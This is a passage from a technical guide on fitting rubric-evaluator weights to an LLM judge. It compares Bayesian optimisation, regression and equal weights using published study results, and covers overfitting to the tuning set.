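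Doumont, Fan and colleagues (2025) went further in *We Still Don't Understand High-Dimensional Bayesian Optimization* and used a linear surrogate. It matched the best existing methods on problems with 60 to about 6,000 dimensions, but only after they projected the settings onto a sphere. Without the projection, a linear model always proposes a trial at the edge of the search space, because its predicted mean and uncertainty both grow towards the edges. By the same reasoning, if the weights must sum to one, it would propose a corner, where a single criterion has all the weight.

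These successes required many trials. *IQS-BO* (2026), which uses a pre-trained model to propose each trial, beat Hvarfner and colleagues' method on problems with 20 to 200 dimensions, using 700 trials per run. *Fast Bayesian Optimization Through Linear Models* (2026) allows 500 trials for problems with 12 to 33 dimensions and 1,000 for those with 60 or more. Few teams could run that many trials if each one required regrading the tuning set.

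An eight-criterion rubric has only seven free weights, well within even the old limit. The 87 attributes that Cao and colleagues used would give 86 free weights, but weights can be tested on stored scores, so running thousands of trials is practical even with that many dimensions. Usually, fewer than ten settings need new model calls.

The size of the tuning set is likely to limit results more than the search method does. Zhao and colleagues proved a bound on how far the best weights found on $N$ validation examples can fall short of the best possible. For $d$ weight parameters, the bound shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{d \log N / N}$, so doubling the number of parameters takes about twice as many examples to keep the same guarantee. The bound is for an exhaustive search over weights on training examples, but the same trade-off applies to rubrics, and a better optimiser doesn't remove it.

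### The loop in pseudocode

For a rubric evaluator with a Gaussian process as the surrogate, the whole search looks like this:

```
J = target judge's scores for the tuning set

run_trial(x):
    C = criterion scores under settings x (reuse stored scores if possible)
    s = combine C using the weights and aggregation rule in x
    return agreement(s, J)

trials = results for equal weights, regression weights
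         and about 10 random settings

while budget remains:
    fit the Gaussian process to trials
    f = highest predicted mean among the settings already tried
    x = settings with the highest expected improvement over f
    if that improvement is too small to matter: stop
    add x and run_trial(x) to trials

best = settings already tried with the highest predicted mean
measure the agreement of best once on the held-out set
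```

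## Results from metrics whose weights were tuned this way

No published study appears to have used Bayesian optimisation to fit a rubric evaluator to an LLM judge. The nearest evidence is *MetaMetrics*, in which Winata and colleagues searched for weights that make a combination of existing automatic metrics agree with human ratings. The arithmetic is the same for a rubric, with criteria in place of metrics and an LLM judge in place of people, but the gains may differ in size. *Composable Cross-prompt Essay Scoring by Merging Models* (2025) used a similar search to merge several essay-scoring models into one, and also measured agreement with human raters.

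### The MetaMetrics set-up

Some of the component metrics, such as BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, measure how much wording an output shares with a reference text. Others use neural networks, including G-Eval, which is an LLM judge because it prompts GPT-4 to score a summary.

These metrics have different scales, so the program clips each score to the metric's valid range, rescales it to between 0 and 1, and subtracts it from 1 if lower scores are better. MetricX-23, a neural translation metric, runs from 0 (best) to 25 (worst), so a score of 5 becomes 0.2 after rescaling and 0.8 after subtraction.

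The combined score is a weighted sum. In the translation version, each weight is between 0 and 1, and the weights need not add up to 1. The Gaussian process used the Matérn 5/2 kernel. Each search started from 5 initial points and then ran 100 trials, or 40 for question answering.

| Task | Tuning items | Test items |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, SummEval | 510 | 1,190 |
| Summaries, BenchmarkLLM | 1,035 | 2,415 |
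| Translation, WMT | 150,343 | 136,260 |
| Question answering, four datasets | 7,675 | 17,909 |
| Captions, Flickr8k | 1,746 | 4,076 |
| Captions, THumB | 600 | 1,400 |
| Choosing the better response, RewardBench | 125,148 | 8,108 |

The weights were tuned to match human ratings or preferences, except that the tuning data for RewardBench, a test of models that predict which response is better, include a synthetic dataset called Magpie. That task therefore does not purely measure agreement with people.

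Winata and colleagues justify Bayesian optimisation by saying that the objective takes a lot of computation to evaluate, but their trials only reweighted stored scores. G-Eval took 51 minutes to score the 510 tuning summaries from SummEval, while the search for weights took 11 minutes with all the metrics and 3 minutes with only two. A random search would have been just as practical, but they did not report one.

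### Scores against simpler combinations

The paper compares the tuned weights with equal weights, a simple weighted average, and boosted trees. It doesn't explain how the weights in the weighted average were set. Boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones, so they can capture thresholds and interactions that a weighted sum can't.

| Test | Best existing metric | Equal weights | Simple weighted average | Bayesian optimisation | Boosted trees |
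|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, no LLM-based metrics | 0.140 | 0.151 | 0.159 | 0.174 | 0.210 |
| SummEval, with LLM-based metrics | 0.422 | not reported | not reported | 0.433 | 0.424 |
| BenchmarkLLM | 0.261 | 0.263 | 0.286 | 0.349 | 0.405 |
| WMT23, with reference translations | 0.825 | 0.824 | 0.827 | 0.819 | 0.825 |
| WMT23, without references | 0.808 | 0.801 | 0.802 | 0.801 | 0.805 |
| Question answering, combined | 0.494 | 0.449 | 0.484 | 0.512 | 0.536 |
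| Captions, mean of two datasets | 0.403 | not reported | not reported | 0.496 | 0.474 |
| RewardBench | 94.1% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 93.5% | 92.9% |

The WMT23 figures are averages of several correlations and accuracies, and the RewardBench figures are accuracies. The rest are Kendall's tau, which for summaries is averaged over the rated qualities.

On SummEval, where people rated news summaries for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, the tuned combination of metrics reached a mean tau of 0.433, compared with 0.422 for G-Eval alone. Limiting the search to G-Eval and UniEval, another model-based metric, gave 0.437, and boosted trees with the same two metrics gave 0.447. Winata and colleagues report no confidence intervals. A single tau from 1,190 summaries has a standard error of nearly 0.02, although much of that variation cancels when comparing two metrics on the same summaries.

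The paper doesn't report a plain average of G-Eval and UniEval, so the gain over G-Eval might come from adding a second good metric rather than from tuning the weights. The paper's equally weighted average scored only 0.151, but it is unclear whether that average included those two metrics.

The translation result is the least favourable to tuning. It comes from WMT, an annual machine-translation conference that also runs a competition between metrics. The Gaussian process was tuned on expert annotations of over 150,000 translations but scored 0.819, below equal weights (0.824) and the simple weighted average (0.827). Winata and colleagues write that their metric outperformed all baselines, including these averages, but their table contradicts this, even for the boosted trees.

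Part of the explanation could be that the search maximised tau on single translations, while the overall score also includes Pearson correlations and rankings of whole systems. For English–German, Pearson's correlation on single translations was 0.638 with tuned weights and 0.688 with equal weights. But tuning didn't help even on pairwise accuracy with ties, the measure closest to the objective, which averaged 0.580 over the three language pairs with both sets of weights.

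Tuning did better on question answering, where the candidate metrics varied more in quality. METEOR alone (0.494) beat both averages, and the tuned weights (0.512) beat METEOR. The exception was SemEval, a set of commonsense questions about short texts, which had only 90 items for tuning. On its 210 test items, the tuned weights scored 0.464, equal weights 0.487, and ROUGE alone 0.521. With so few items, the gap between tuned and equal weights could easily be chance.

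The SemEval weights look odd because five of the 12 metrics used in the search rate qualities of computer code, such as readability and style, although the questions have nothing to do with code. A small sample doesn't fully explain this, since the code-style metric also received weight when the search used all 7,675 items. Scores on the code metrics probably partly reflect general quality. The same can happen with a rubric criterion, so its name doesn't reliably show what its weight rewards.

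Boosted trees beat the tuned weights on most of the tests, by as much as 0.056 on BenchmarkLLM. A team could use them instead of a weighted sum, but the evaluator would be much harder to inspect.

Winata and colleagues also tried a more flexible formula that Bayesian optimisation could tune. Their "multiplicative" version multiplies the metrics in pairs and takes a weighted sum of the products, so nine metrics would need 36 weights.

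| Formula | WMT23, with references | WMT23, without references | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.819 | 0.801 | 93.5% |
| Multiplicative | 0.822 | 0.798 | 91.2% |
| Both together | 0.818 | 0.803 | 92.1% |

The linear formula scored higher on RewardBench and the multiplicative one on translation. The paper recommends the linear formula and suggests that the multiplicative one's extra dimensions made the search harder. This is plausible for RewardBench, where the multiplicative formula lost 2.3 points. On translation, the differences are too small to show which formula is better, and the multiplicative one still scored below equal weights.

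The caption experiments are the best evidence that tuned weights can transfer between datasets. Weights tuned on THumB scored 0.638 on Flickr8k, compared with 0.664 for weights tuned on Flickr8k itself and 0.603 for the best single metric. Weights tuned on Flickr8k scored 0.298 on THumB, compared with 0.329 for weights tuned on THumB itself and 0.292 for the best single metric. Boosted trees transferred less predictably. Training them on the other dataset lowered their score on Flickr8k from 0.670 to 0.595 but raised it on THumB from 0.277 to 0.323. The paper doesn't report an equally weighted average for captions, so it's unclear how much of the improvement over single metrics came from tuning.

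On RewardBench, tuned weights beat equal weights by one point, mostly because they scored higher on a category of difficult chat prompts (86.2% against 83.1%). Winata and colleagues reported that their method ranked fifth out of 155 on the leaderboard as of 16 November 2024 and had the fewest parameters of any entry. That ranking doesn't show how the method would compare with current models.

### MetaMetrics-MT in the 2024 competition

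Anugraha and colleagues applied the same method to the WMT24 competition with nine candidate metrics that use reference translations. Only three received non-zero weights: MetricX-23-XXL (1.00), XCOMET-XL (0.27) and COMET (0.21). Their best entry switched to metrics that need no reference whenever a reference was missing. It scored 0.725 overall, compared with 0.721 for MetricX-24, and the two shared the top rank.

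This is a good result for metrics that all fit on a 40 GB graphics card, but it doesn't show how much tuning helped, because the published comparison includes neither an equally weighted average of the candidates nor MetricX-23-XXL on its own. MetricX-23-XXL has about two-thirds of the total weight, so much of the performance may have come from it.

Anugraha and colleagues also tuned separate weights for each language pair in their tuning data. For English–German, pairwise accuracy on single translations was 0.542 with or without this step, and the overall score was 0.723 with it and 0.724 without.

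The version that used no reference translations did worse. Its best overall score was 0.688, compared with 0.714 for MetricX-24's reference-free version and 0.711 for gemba_esa. Anugraha and colleagues suggest that stronger components might help, such as GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o mini. The only LLM judge among their six candidates, GEMBA-MQM with GPT-4o mini, had a weight of zero. That result concerns one prompt with one small model, so it is not evidence against using LLM judges as components.

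### Later tests on other tasks and on rubrics

A later test suggests that the choice of component metrics can matter more than their weights. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fitted boosted trees to human feedback on five tasks, using the metrics from *MetaMetrics*. The table gives Kendall's tau with that feedback.

| Task | Metrics from *MetaMetrics*, boosted trees | Best existing single metric |
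|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.127 | 0.246 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.204 | 0.327 |
| Product descriptions | −0.214 | 0.193 |
| Code completion | 0.025 | 0.138 |
| Travel planning | −0.119 | 0.074 |

The combination did worse than a single metric every time. Two of the datasets are small (100 product descriptions and 72 travel plans), and none of these metrics was designed for the last three tasks. The test didn't use Bayesian optimisation, so it is evidence about the components, not the search.

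Ryan and colleagues' own method has a language model write criteria for the task, adds existing metrics that look relevant, and combines them by regression. On product descriptions it reached 0.334 with GPT-4o mini as the grading model and 0.382 with Qwen3-32B. The fitting method changed along with the components, but a difference of more than half a point is far larger than any between weighting methods in *MetaMetrics*. A team whose rubric agrees poorly with its target judge should probably rewrite the criteria before spending much time tuning the weights.

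*EcomWriteBench* (2026), a benchmark for e-commerce writing, tests weights on an actual rubric, again with human preference as the target. Equal weights agreed with people on about 82.5% of pairs, one set of learned weights for all tasks on 85.2%, and separate weights for each task on 89.0%. Separate weights helped more here than Anugraha and colleagues found for language pairs, perhaps because the qualities people want differ more between kinds of writing than between translations into different languages. Separate weights also require preference data for every task, which is easier to get when an LLM judge supplies the labels.

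### Why useful metrics get zero weight

All three sizes of MetricX-23 correlated well with human ratings in Anugraha and colleagues' data, but the search kept only the largest. Similarly, in Winata and colleagues' work, the search often dropped either ROUGE or its close variant ROUGE-L. A metric gets zero weight if it adds nothing to the metrics already in the combination, however well it does alone.

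A two-criterion example shows how this happens. Suppose accuracy correlates with the target at $r_1 = 0.60$, completeness at $r_2 = 0.54$, and the two with each other at $\rho = 0.90$. With all scores standardised, the regression weight on completeness is

$$\beta_2 = \frac{r_2 - \rho\, r_1}{1 - \rho^2} = \frac{0.54 - 0.90 \times 0.60}{1 - 0.81} = 0.$$

Completeness predicts the target almost as well as accuracy does, but it adds nothing that the accuracy score doesn't already provide. If $r_2$ were 0.50, its weight would be −0.21, and a search that forbids negative weights would set it to zero. If the team removed accuracy from the rubric, completeness would get all the weight and agreement would fall only from 0.60 to 0.54.

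The search may keep one of two similar criteria and drop the other by chance. If both correlate with the target at 0.60, putting all the weight on either one gives a correlation of 0.60, and splitting it evenly gives 0.616. Because the even split improves the correlation so little, a noisy search may settle on almost any division of the weight between them.

In Winata and colleagues' results, different combinations of metrics sometimes reached the same score. For fluency on SummEval, the search over all metrics put the entire weight on G-Eval, while the search over just G-Eval and UniEval used both, and tau was 0.409 each time. UniEval alone reached 0.359, so it was somewhat informative even though the first search gave it no weight. On the combined question-answering data, a search over all metrics and a search over the five best both scored 0.512, but the two combinations had only METEOR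 and ROUGE in common.

Winata and colleagues attribute the sparse weights to the Gaussian process. This seems mistaken, because the Gaussian process models agreement as a function of the weights and does not favour zeros. The limits on the weights are a likelier cause, since any metric that would do best with a negative weight ends up at the lower limit of zero.

Another fitting method can give the same metrics quite different weights. Ryan and colleagues chose partial least squares partly because their metrics were often highly correlated. In its simplest form, this method makes each metric's weight proportional to its covariance with the human labels. In the example above, it would weight accuracy and completeness in the ratio 0.60 to 0.54, whereas ordinary regression gives completeness a weight of zero.

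Non-zero weights also need careful interpretation, because a metric's influence depends on its weight multiplied by the standard deviation of its scores. A weight of 1.00 on scores with a standard deviation of 0.05 has less influence than a weight of 0.27 on scores with a standard deviation of 0.20. Anugraha and colleagues don't report these standard deviations, so readers can't tell from the weights alone how much each metric matters.

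Dropping a zero-weight criterion from a rubric is risky because the criteria may not stay correlated. If a new chatbot gives accurate but incomplete answers, an evaluator without a completeness criterion will miss the problem. Before dropping a criterion, a team can measure how well that criterion alone agrees with the target judge, then refit the weights without the criterion most correlated with it. If the weight moves to the zero-weight criterion and agreement barely changes, the two were substitutes.

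A team that wants a short rubric can also set a limit on its length. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) tunes rubric weights to predict which runs of a coding agent will turn out better, and sets a maximum number of non-zero weights in advance. Repeating such a search with different limits would show how much each extra criterion improves agreement.

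## When equal weights or ordinary regression do as well

In *MetaMetrics*, a plain average of translation metrics agreed with people slightly better than a combination weighted by 100 trials of Bayesian optimisation. If the criterion scores are already stored and the evaluator is a weighted sum of them, a formula gives the best weights for some agreement statistics, and random search can find good weights for the others in about a minute. Equal weights often do nearly as well.

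### The least-squares solution

Least squares chooses the weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that minimise the squared error

$$\sum_i \Big(J_i - b - \sum_k w_k c_{ik}\Big)^2.$$

Let $S$ be the covariance matrix of the criterion scores on the tuning set, and let $q$ be the vector of covariances between each criterion's score and the judge's score. The ordinary regression weights are $w = S^{-1}q$, which take almost no time to compute for 500 outputs and eight criteria.

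These weights also give the highest possible Pearson correlation on the tuning set. Let $s^*$ be the regression's score and $R$ its correlation with the judge. The part of the judge's score that the regression fails to explain is uncorrelated with every criterion, and therefore with every weighted sum of criteria. It follows that for any other weights

$$r\big(s(w), J\big) = r\big(s(w), s^*\big) \times R.$$

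A correlation can't exceed 1, so no weighting can do better than $R$. The equation also shows how much lower the correlation is with other weights. If the equally weighted scores correlate with the regression's scores at 0.96, equal weights achieve 96% of $R$.

Suppose a rubric has three criteria with standardised scores, and each pair of criteria correlates at 0.5. Accuracy correlates with the judge's score at 0.64, completeness at 0.52 and tone at 0.44. Least squares gives weights of 0.48, 0.24 and 0.08, or 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 after dividing by their sum.

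| Weighting | Accuracy, completeness, tone | Correlation with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy alone | 1, 0, 0 | 0.640 |
| Equal weights | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.653 |
| Proportional to each criterion's own correlation | 0.400, 0.325, 0.275 | 0.667 |
| Least squares | 0.600, 0.300, 0.100 | 0.684 |

The third row is the simplest form of partial least squares, the method that Ryan and colleagues use.

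If a team forbids negative weights, non-negative least squares, a standard routine, gives the highest correlation that non-negative weights can reach, as long as at least one such weighting correlates positively with the judge. If two criteria have identical scores, $S$ has no inverse, but ridge regression makes it invertible by adding a small constant to each variance.

When the judge picks a winner from two responses instead of scoring each one, logistic regression does the same job. Cao and colleagues fitted

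$$P(\text{judge picks A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w^\top d)}},$$

where $d$ records which response has more of each attribute. This also needs no search over settings, because the fitting problem has no false peaks to get stuck on.

### Random search for the other statistics

Kendall's tau has no such formula, and neither does weighted kappa once the evaluator rounds its scores to whole numbers. Regression weights are still a good first guess. If the scores follow a joint normal distribution, tau equals $\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin r$, so the weights that maximise Pearson's correlation also maximise tau. In the example, tau would be about 0.48 with the regression weights and 0.45 with equal weights. This relation is less reliable when scores are coarse or skewed, and a search may then find better weights.

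Calculating tau for 500 outputs takes a few milliseconds at most, so such a search can test 10,000 weightings in about a minute. With three criteria, it can test every weighting in steps of 0.01, because there are only 5,151.

Eight criteria allow too many combinations for a fine grid, but random search still works. Among 5,000 random weightings, there is a 99% chance that at least one is in the best 0.1%. With seven free weights, however, that 0.1% can cover more than a third of the range in every direction, so the best one found may still be far from the optimum. After the random stage, the program should therefore make small changes to the best weighting and keep any that improve agreement.

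With Bayesian optimisation, fitting the surrogate model and choosing the next trial would usually take longer than just running the trial.

### Where Bayesian optimisation keeps an advantage

Bayesian optimisation is more useful when each trial requires new model calls. In the earlier estimate, regrading the tuning set took 4,000 calls and about 14 minutes, so a team might be able to run only 50 or 100 trials. A surrogate model that steers the search away from bad settings is then worth the computing time. These searches also tend to include several kinds of settings, such as the grading model, the prompt and the number of samples per score. Regression can't choose among them, because changing any of them changes the criterion scores.

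Even then, the linear weights should usually stay out of the Bayesian search. For each combination of settings $\theta$, the program can grade the tuning set, fit the weights by least squares, and return the best correlation as the result of the trial:

$$R(\theta) = \frac{\sqrt{q_\theta^\top S_\theta^{-1} q_\theta}}{\sigma_J}.$$

For a rubric with eight criteria, fitting the weights by regression removes seven dimensions from the search. It is safer to fit the weights on one part of the tuning set and measure agreement on another, so that no prompt is chosen just because its weights happened to fit well.

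Random search with the same number of trials is still the right baseline. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues compared it with Bayesian search over worked examples and found a significant difference on only one of three tasks.

### Why the weights often matter little

The classic case for equal weights is Robyn Dawes's psychology paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Dawes called a linear model "proper" if its weights are the best ones for predicting some outcome, such as a student's grades in graduate school, and "improper" if its weights are chosen some other way, such as by making them all equal. Regression is the standard way to find proper weights. Earlier research had shown that proper models predict better than clinical intuition. Dawes presented evidence that improper models do too, and described equal weighting as "quite robust". One of the paper's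 examples used equal weights to help choose bullets for the Denver police.

Daniel Kahneman, summarising Dawes, says that an equally weighted formula is likely to predict new cases as accurately as the regression that fit the original sample best (quoted in Cook, 2013, *Robustness of equal weights*). He requires each score to have some validity as a predictor and all the scores to be on comparable scales. For a rubric, the second condition means standardising the criterion scores first.

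Dawes's results don't carry over directly to tuning against an LLM judge. Dawes compared equal weights with experts' overall verdicts as ways to predict real outcomes, whereas here the judge's overall verdict is the target. An equally weighted rubric might predict user satisfaction better than the judge does while agreeing poorly with the judge.

The arithmetic behind the robustness is simple. Suppose there are $K$ standardised criteria, every pair correlates at $\rho$, and the weights add up to 1. The correlation between the weighted score and the equally weighted score is

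$$\sqrt{\frac{\rho + (1-\rho)/K}{\rho + (1-\rho)\sum_k w_k^2}}.$$

For weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the squares add up to 0.46. If each pair of criteria correlates at 0.5, the formula gives a correlation of $\sqrt{0.667/0.730}$, or 0.96, between the weighted and equal-weight scores. The scores barely change, even though one criterion has six times the weight of another, because an answer that does well on one criterion tends to do well on the others.

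| Correlation between each pair of criteria | Correlation of 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 with equal weights |
|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 0.91 |
| 0 | 0.85 |
| −0.3 | 0.67 |

Even with a correlation of 0.96, the two weightings would rank about one pair of outputs in ten in opposite orders if the scores were normally distributed.

### Equal weights in recent rubric studies

Three studies from 2026 compared equal rubric weights with unequal ones. Their targets were human judgements or benchmark labels, not the verdicts of an LLM judge.

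*From Relevance to Utility* (Lu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) describes the rubrics behind Yuanbao Search, Tencent's AI search engine. For each query, language models write a rubric that lists what the retrieved documents should contain, how much each item counts, and which defects lose points. In a test on 2,000 pairs of document sets, scores from the full rubric agreed with human verdicts on 79.3% of pairs, and scores from the same rubric with equal weights agreed on 79.0%.

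Lu and colleagues conclude that every component of the rubric is effective, but their evidence for the weights is a net difference of six pairs out of 2,000, which could easily be chance. Removing other components reduced agreement far more, to 72.8% without the list of defects and 74.3% without the detailed sub-criteria. With no rubric at all, agreement was 68.7%.

*ReFigBench* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests how well coding agents can rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides. GPT-5.4 scores the slides on a rubric that gives 20 points for text accuracy, 30 for structure, 15 for layout, 25 for editability and 10 for visual detail. Fan, Wei and colleagues used stored scores on 1,000 figures to recalculate the ranking of ten agent configurations under twelve sets of weights. Each ranking had a Spearman correlation of at least 0.95 with the default ranking.

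They also compared the average scores with ratings derived from 4,270 blinded human comparisons. The Pearson correlation was 0.958 with the default weights and 0.972 with equal weights, and it stayed between 0.900 and 0.975 across all twelve sets of weights. This was an easy test because the configurations' average scores ranged from 61 to 77 and human raters clearly separated the top four from the rest. Configurations with similar scores sometimes changed order.

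The third study found a benefit from changing the weights without using any labels. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, worried that a rubric with several overlapping criteria counts the same quality more than once. Their "whitened uniform" weights first transform the criterion scores so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, then weight the transformed scores equally. In terms of the original scores, the weights are

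$$w = S^{-1/2}\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Suppose two of three standardised criteria correlate at 0.9 and the third is unrelated to both. Equal weights give the overlapping pair 67% of the total, and whitened weights give it 59%. When every pair of standardised criteria has the same correlation, as in the earlier example, whitening gives equal weights.

Shen and colleagues compared three ways of weighting their rubrics on two benchmarks. JudgeBench has its own labels for 350 pairs of answers to difficult questions, and PPE has about 10,200 human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers.

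| Grading model and benchmark | Equal weights | Weights from a language model | Whitened weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, JudgeBench | 70.0% | 72.4% | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o, PPE | 71.2% | 72.6% | 73.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, JudgeBench | 61.1% | 63.5% | 64.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B, PPE | 68.2% | 69.7% | 70.9% |

The gain on JudgeBench with GPT-4o is only about 12 pairs, which is weak evidence on its own. PPE is large enough that chance is an unlikely explanation, and the three methods rank in the same order in every row. Whitening also seemed to help more when the procedure searched longer for new criteria. At the longest setting, whitened weights scored 73.1% on JudgeBench, compared with 66.3% for equal weights.

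The choice of criteria mattered much more than their weights. A rubric that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any sample answers scored 42.9% on JudgeBench, 27 points below the improved rubric with equal weights.

None of these studies fitted its weights to labels, so they can't show how much fitting would add. In *EcomWriteBench*, a single set of weights fitted to labels and used for all tasks beat equal weights by 2.7 points.

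### Conflicting criteria, vetoes and pass marks

Weights matter more when criteria are negatively correlated. Suppose a rubric scores completeness and brevity, and one team weights them 0.7 and 0.3 while another uses 0.3 and 0.7. If the criteria correlate at 0.6, the two teams' scores correlate at 0.92. If the criteria correlate at −0.6, as they might when thorough answers are long, the teams' scores correlate at only 0.22, and the choice of weights largely determines which answers score highest.

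*ReFigBench* contains a conflict of this kind. Each agent built its slides in two ways, by writing code directly and by using a specialised PowerPoint workflow. In all five combinations of model and agent software, the specialised workflow improved text accuracy but made the slides less editable. For the model MiniMax-M3, it raised the total score by 3.3 points when editability had no weight and lowered it by 1.9 when editability had 40 of the 100 points. The effect changes sign at an editability weight of 25.3, almost exactly the default of 25. The weights therefore determine whether the workflow is worth using for MiniMax-M3, although they hardly affect the overall ranking.

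A veto is even harder to reproduce with equal weights. Suppose the target judge rejects any unsafe answer, however good it is otherwise. In a weighted sum of scores between 0 and 1, safety needs more than half the total weight to guarantee that an unsafe answer with full marks elsewhere ranks below a safe answer with zero elsewhere. Equal weights over eight criteria give safety only an eighth. Adding an explicit veto to the evaluator is simpler than searching for a large enough weight. If unsafe answers are rare, overall agreement may still look excellent without a veto, so the team should check those answers separately.

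Pass marks magnify small differences between weightings. In the refund example, a pass mark of 0.75 accepts answers B and C under equal weights, but A and C under weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. In larger samples, if two normally distributed scores correlate at 0.96 and a team keeps the top 10% of outputs, about a fifth of the outputs selected by one score would miss the cut under the other.

### What fitted weights added

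In *SAJA*, Kola, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use a language model to score every criterion in a single call, then train a small model to predict the human label from those scores. Options for the small model include ridge regression, a support vector machine and a random forest (a collection of decision trees).

With GPT-4.1 as the grading model, a random forest reached a Spearman correlation of 0.74 with human ratings of news summaries from SummEval, compared with 0.60 for the uncalibrated judge. On MT-Bench, where people choose between two chatbot answers, a linear support vector machine raised accuracy from 0.78 to 0.86. These gains depended on detailed criteria. With a broader rubric, calibration gave a correlation of 0.66 on SummEval and an accuracy of 0.76 on MT-Bench, lower than the uncalibrated judge's 0.78.

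Much of the improvement in numerical accuracy came from rescaling one score. On SummEval, the root-mean-square error was 1.46 for the uncalibrated judge, 0.52 after rescaling its overall score to match human ratings, and 0.42 with all the criteria. Rescaling didn't improve the ranking, so the gain in Spearman's correlation came from using several criteria. Kola and colleagues compared their method with a single overall score, not with a plain average of the criteria, so they don't show that the fitted weights were necessary.

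They also say that a few hundred labels recover most of the benefit. That holds for SummEval, where a fifth of the labels gave a Pearson correlation of 0.78 and the full set gave 0.81. On MT-Bench, however, a fifth of the labels gave an AUC of 0.46, slightly worse than guessing, compared with 0.82 for the full set. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one.)

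Ryan and colleagues' *AutoMetrics* tests whether combining several metrics beats using the best one. The table gives Kendall's tau with human feedback on validation data for the top-ranked metric alone and for a weighted combination of the top five. The grading model is Qwen3-32B.

| Task | Top metric alone | Top five, fitted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Simplifying sentences | 0.232 | 0.275 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.393 | 0.387 |
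| Product descriptions | 0.353 | 0.474 |
| Code completion | 0.145 | 0.152 |
| Travel planning | 0.356 | 0.329 |

The combination did better than the single metric on three tasks and worse on two. The largest gain, on product descriptions, is uncertain because the single metric's result varied widely between runs. In a separate test on three of the tasks, performance levelled off at about 80 labels. The comparison doesn't include an equally weighted average of the same five metrics, which would have shown how much the fitted weights contributed.

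Fitted weights were more clearly useful for Cao and colleagues, partly because equal weights make little sense for their 87 attributes. Some attributes can be good or bad depending on the dataset. For example, preferred responses tend to be more verbose in one of their datasets and less verbose in another, so a team without labels couldn't tell whether to give verbosity a positive or negative weight.

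They compared reweighting with rubric prompting, which lists the criteria in the judge's prompt and leaves the judge to decide how much each one counts. For each judge and dataset, both methods used the six attributes with the largest fitted weights. The target was again the mixed reference labels, and these are averages over four judges on held-out pairs:

| Method | Agreement with reference labels |
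|---|---|
| Judge without changes | 67.1% |
| Rubric prompting, six attributes | 69.1% |
| Fitted weights, six attributes | 70.9% |
| Fitted weights, 12 attributes | 71.6% |
| Fitted weights, all 87 attributes | 71.9% |

Fitted weights beat rubric prompting on three of the four judges and practically tied with it on the fourth, Qwen3.5-27B. Six attributes gave about 80% of the gain from all 87, so a short rubric with fitted weights may be enough. Fine-tuning the judge on all the training labels did better than reweighting on three of the four judges, but with 256 labels per dataset, reweighting did better on all four.

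Ordinary logistic regression, without Bayesian optimisation, was enough for Cao and colleagues to recover reproducible weights from LLM judges' own choices. When they fitted each half of the data separately, a judge's two sets of weights agreed closely, with a reliability between 0.91 and 0.99. Weights for different judges correlated at only 0.61 on average, so a team that changes its target judge should refit them.

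## Overfitting the tuning set and noise in the judge

A search keeps the trial that agreed best with the judge on the tuning set. That trial usually has good settings, but it was probably also lucky, because its settings happen to suit the particular outputs in the set. Agreement therefore drops on new outputs. A separate problem is that the judge's scores vary from run to run in ways that no rubric evaluator can predict.

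### Why the best trial looks too good

Suppose the tuning set has 100 outputs and an evaluator's true correlation with the judge, over an unlimited supply of outputs, is 0.6. The correlation measured on the tuning set has a standard error of about

$$\frac{1-\rho^2}{\sqrt{n}} = \frac{1 - 0.36}{10} = 0.064.$$

Now suppose the search runs 100 trials, all with a true correlation of 0.6 and with independent errors. The largest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the best trial would show a correlation of about 0.76. That is 0.16 too high, and the search would have found no real improvement, since every setting is equally good.

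Real trials inflate the result less because they all use the same outputs and judge scores. If the tuning set happens to be easy, every trial scores higher, which doesn't help one trial beat another. When the errors of any two trials correlate at $c$, the inflation is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-c}$. In the earlier three-criterion example, scores under equal weights correlated at 0.96 with scores under weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. For normally distributed scores, the errors of two such trials correlate at about 0.94, which cuts the inflation from 0.16 to 0.04.

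For a weighted sum, there is also a limit that extra trials can't exceed, because regression already gives the highest Pearson correlation on the tuning set. With eight criteria and a best possible true correlation of 0.6, regression would give roughly these results:

| Outputs in the tuning set | Correlation on the tuning set | Correlation on new outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
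| 500 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

With 100 outputs, equal weights with a true correlation above 0.56 would therefore beat the fitted ones. A search over prompts has no such limit, because each new prompt can produce new criterion scores. Grading at a non-zero temperature also gives each trial some errors of its own, which brings the inflation closer to the independent case.

Choosing the highest-scoring of several prompts can account for an entire reported gain. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) tested GEPA, a program that uses a language model to rewrite prompts. On 100 validation questions from HotpotQA, the best of nine prompts beat the original by 1.3 points. If none of the nine had been better than the original, the best would still have shown a median gain of 2.6 points by chance. On a set of mathematics problems, the best of three prompts gained 6.0 points,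 which is larger than 95% of the gains chance would produce, and 4.4 of those points carried over to the test set.

### How often tuning makes things worse

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed seven collections of tuning experiments on machine-learning models. They define overtuning as a search replacing its current choice with one that looks better on validation data but does worse on new data. To compare runs, they calculate relative overtuning, which is the drop in performance divided by the largest improvement the search had achieved. If true agreement rose from 0.50 to 0.60 and then fell to 0.57, relative overtuning would be 0.3.

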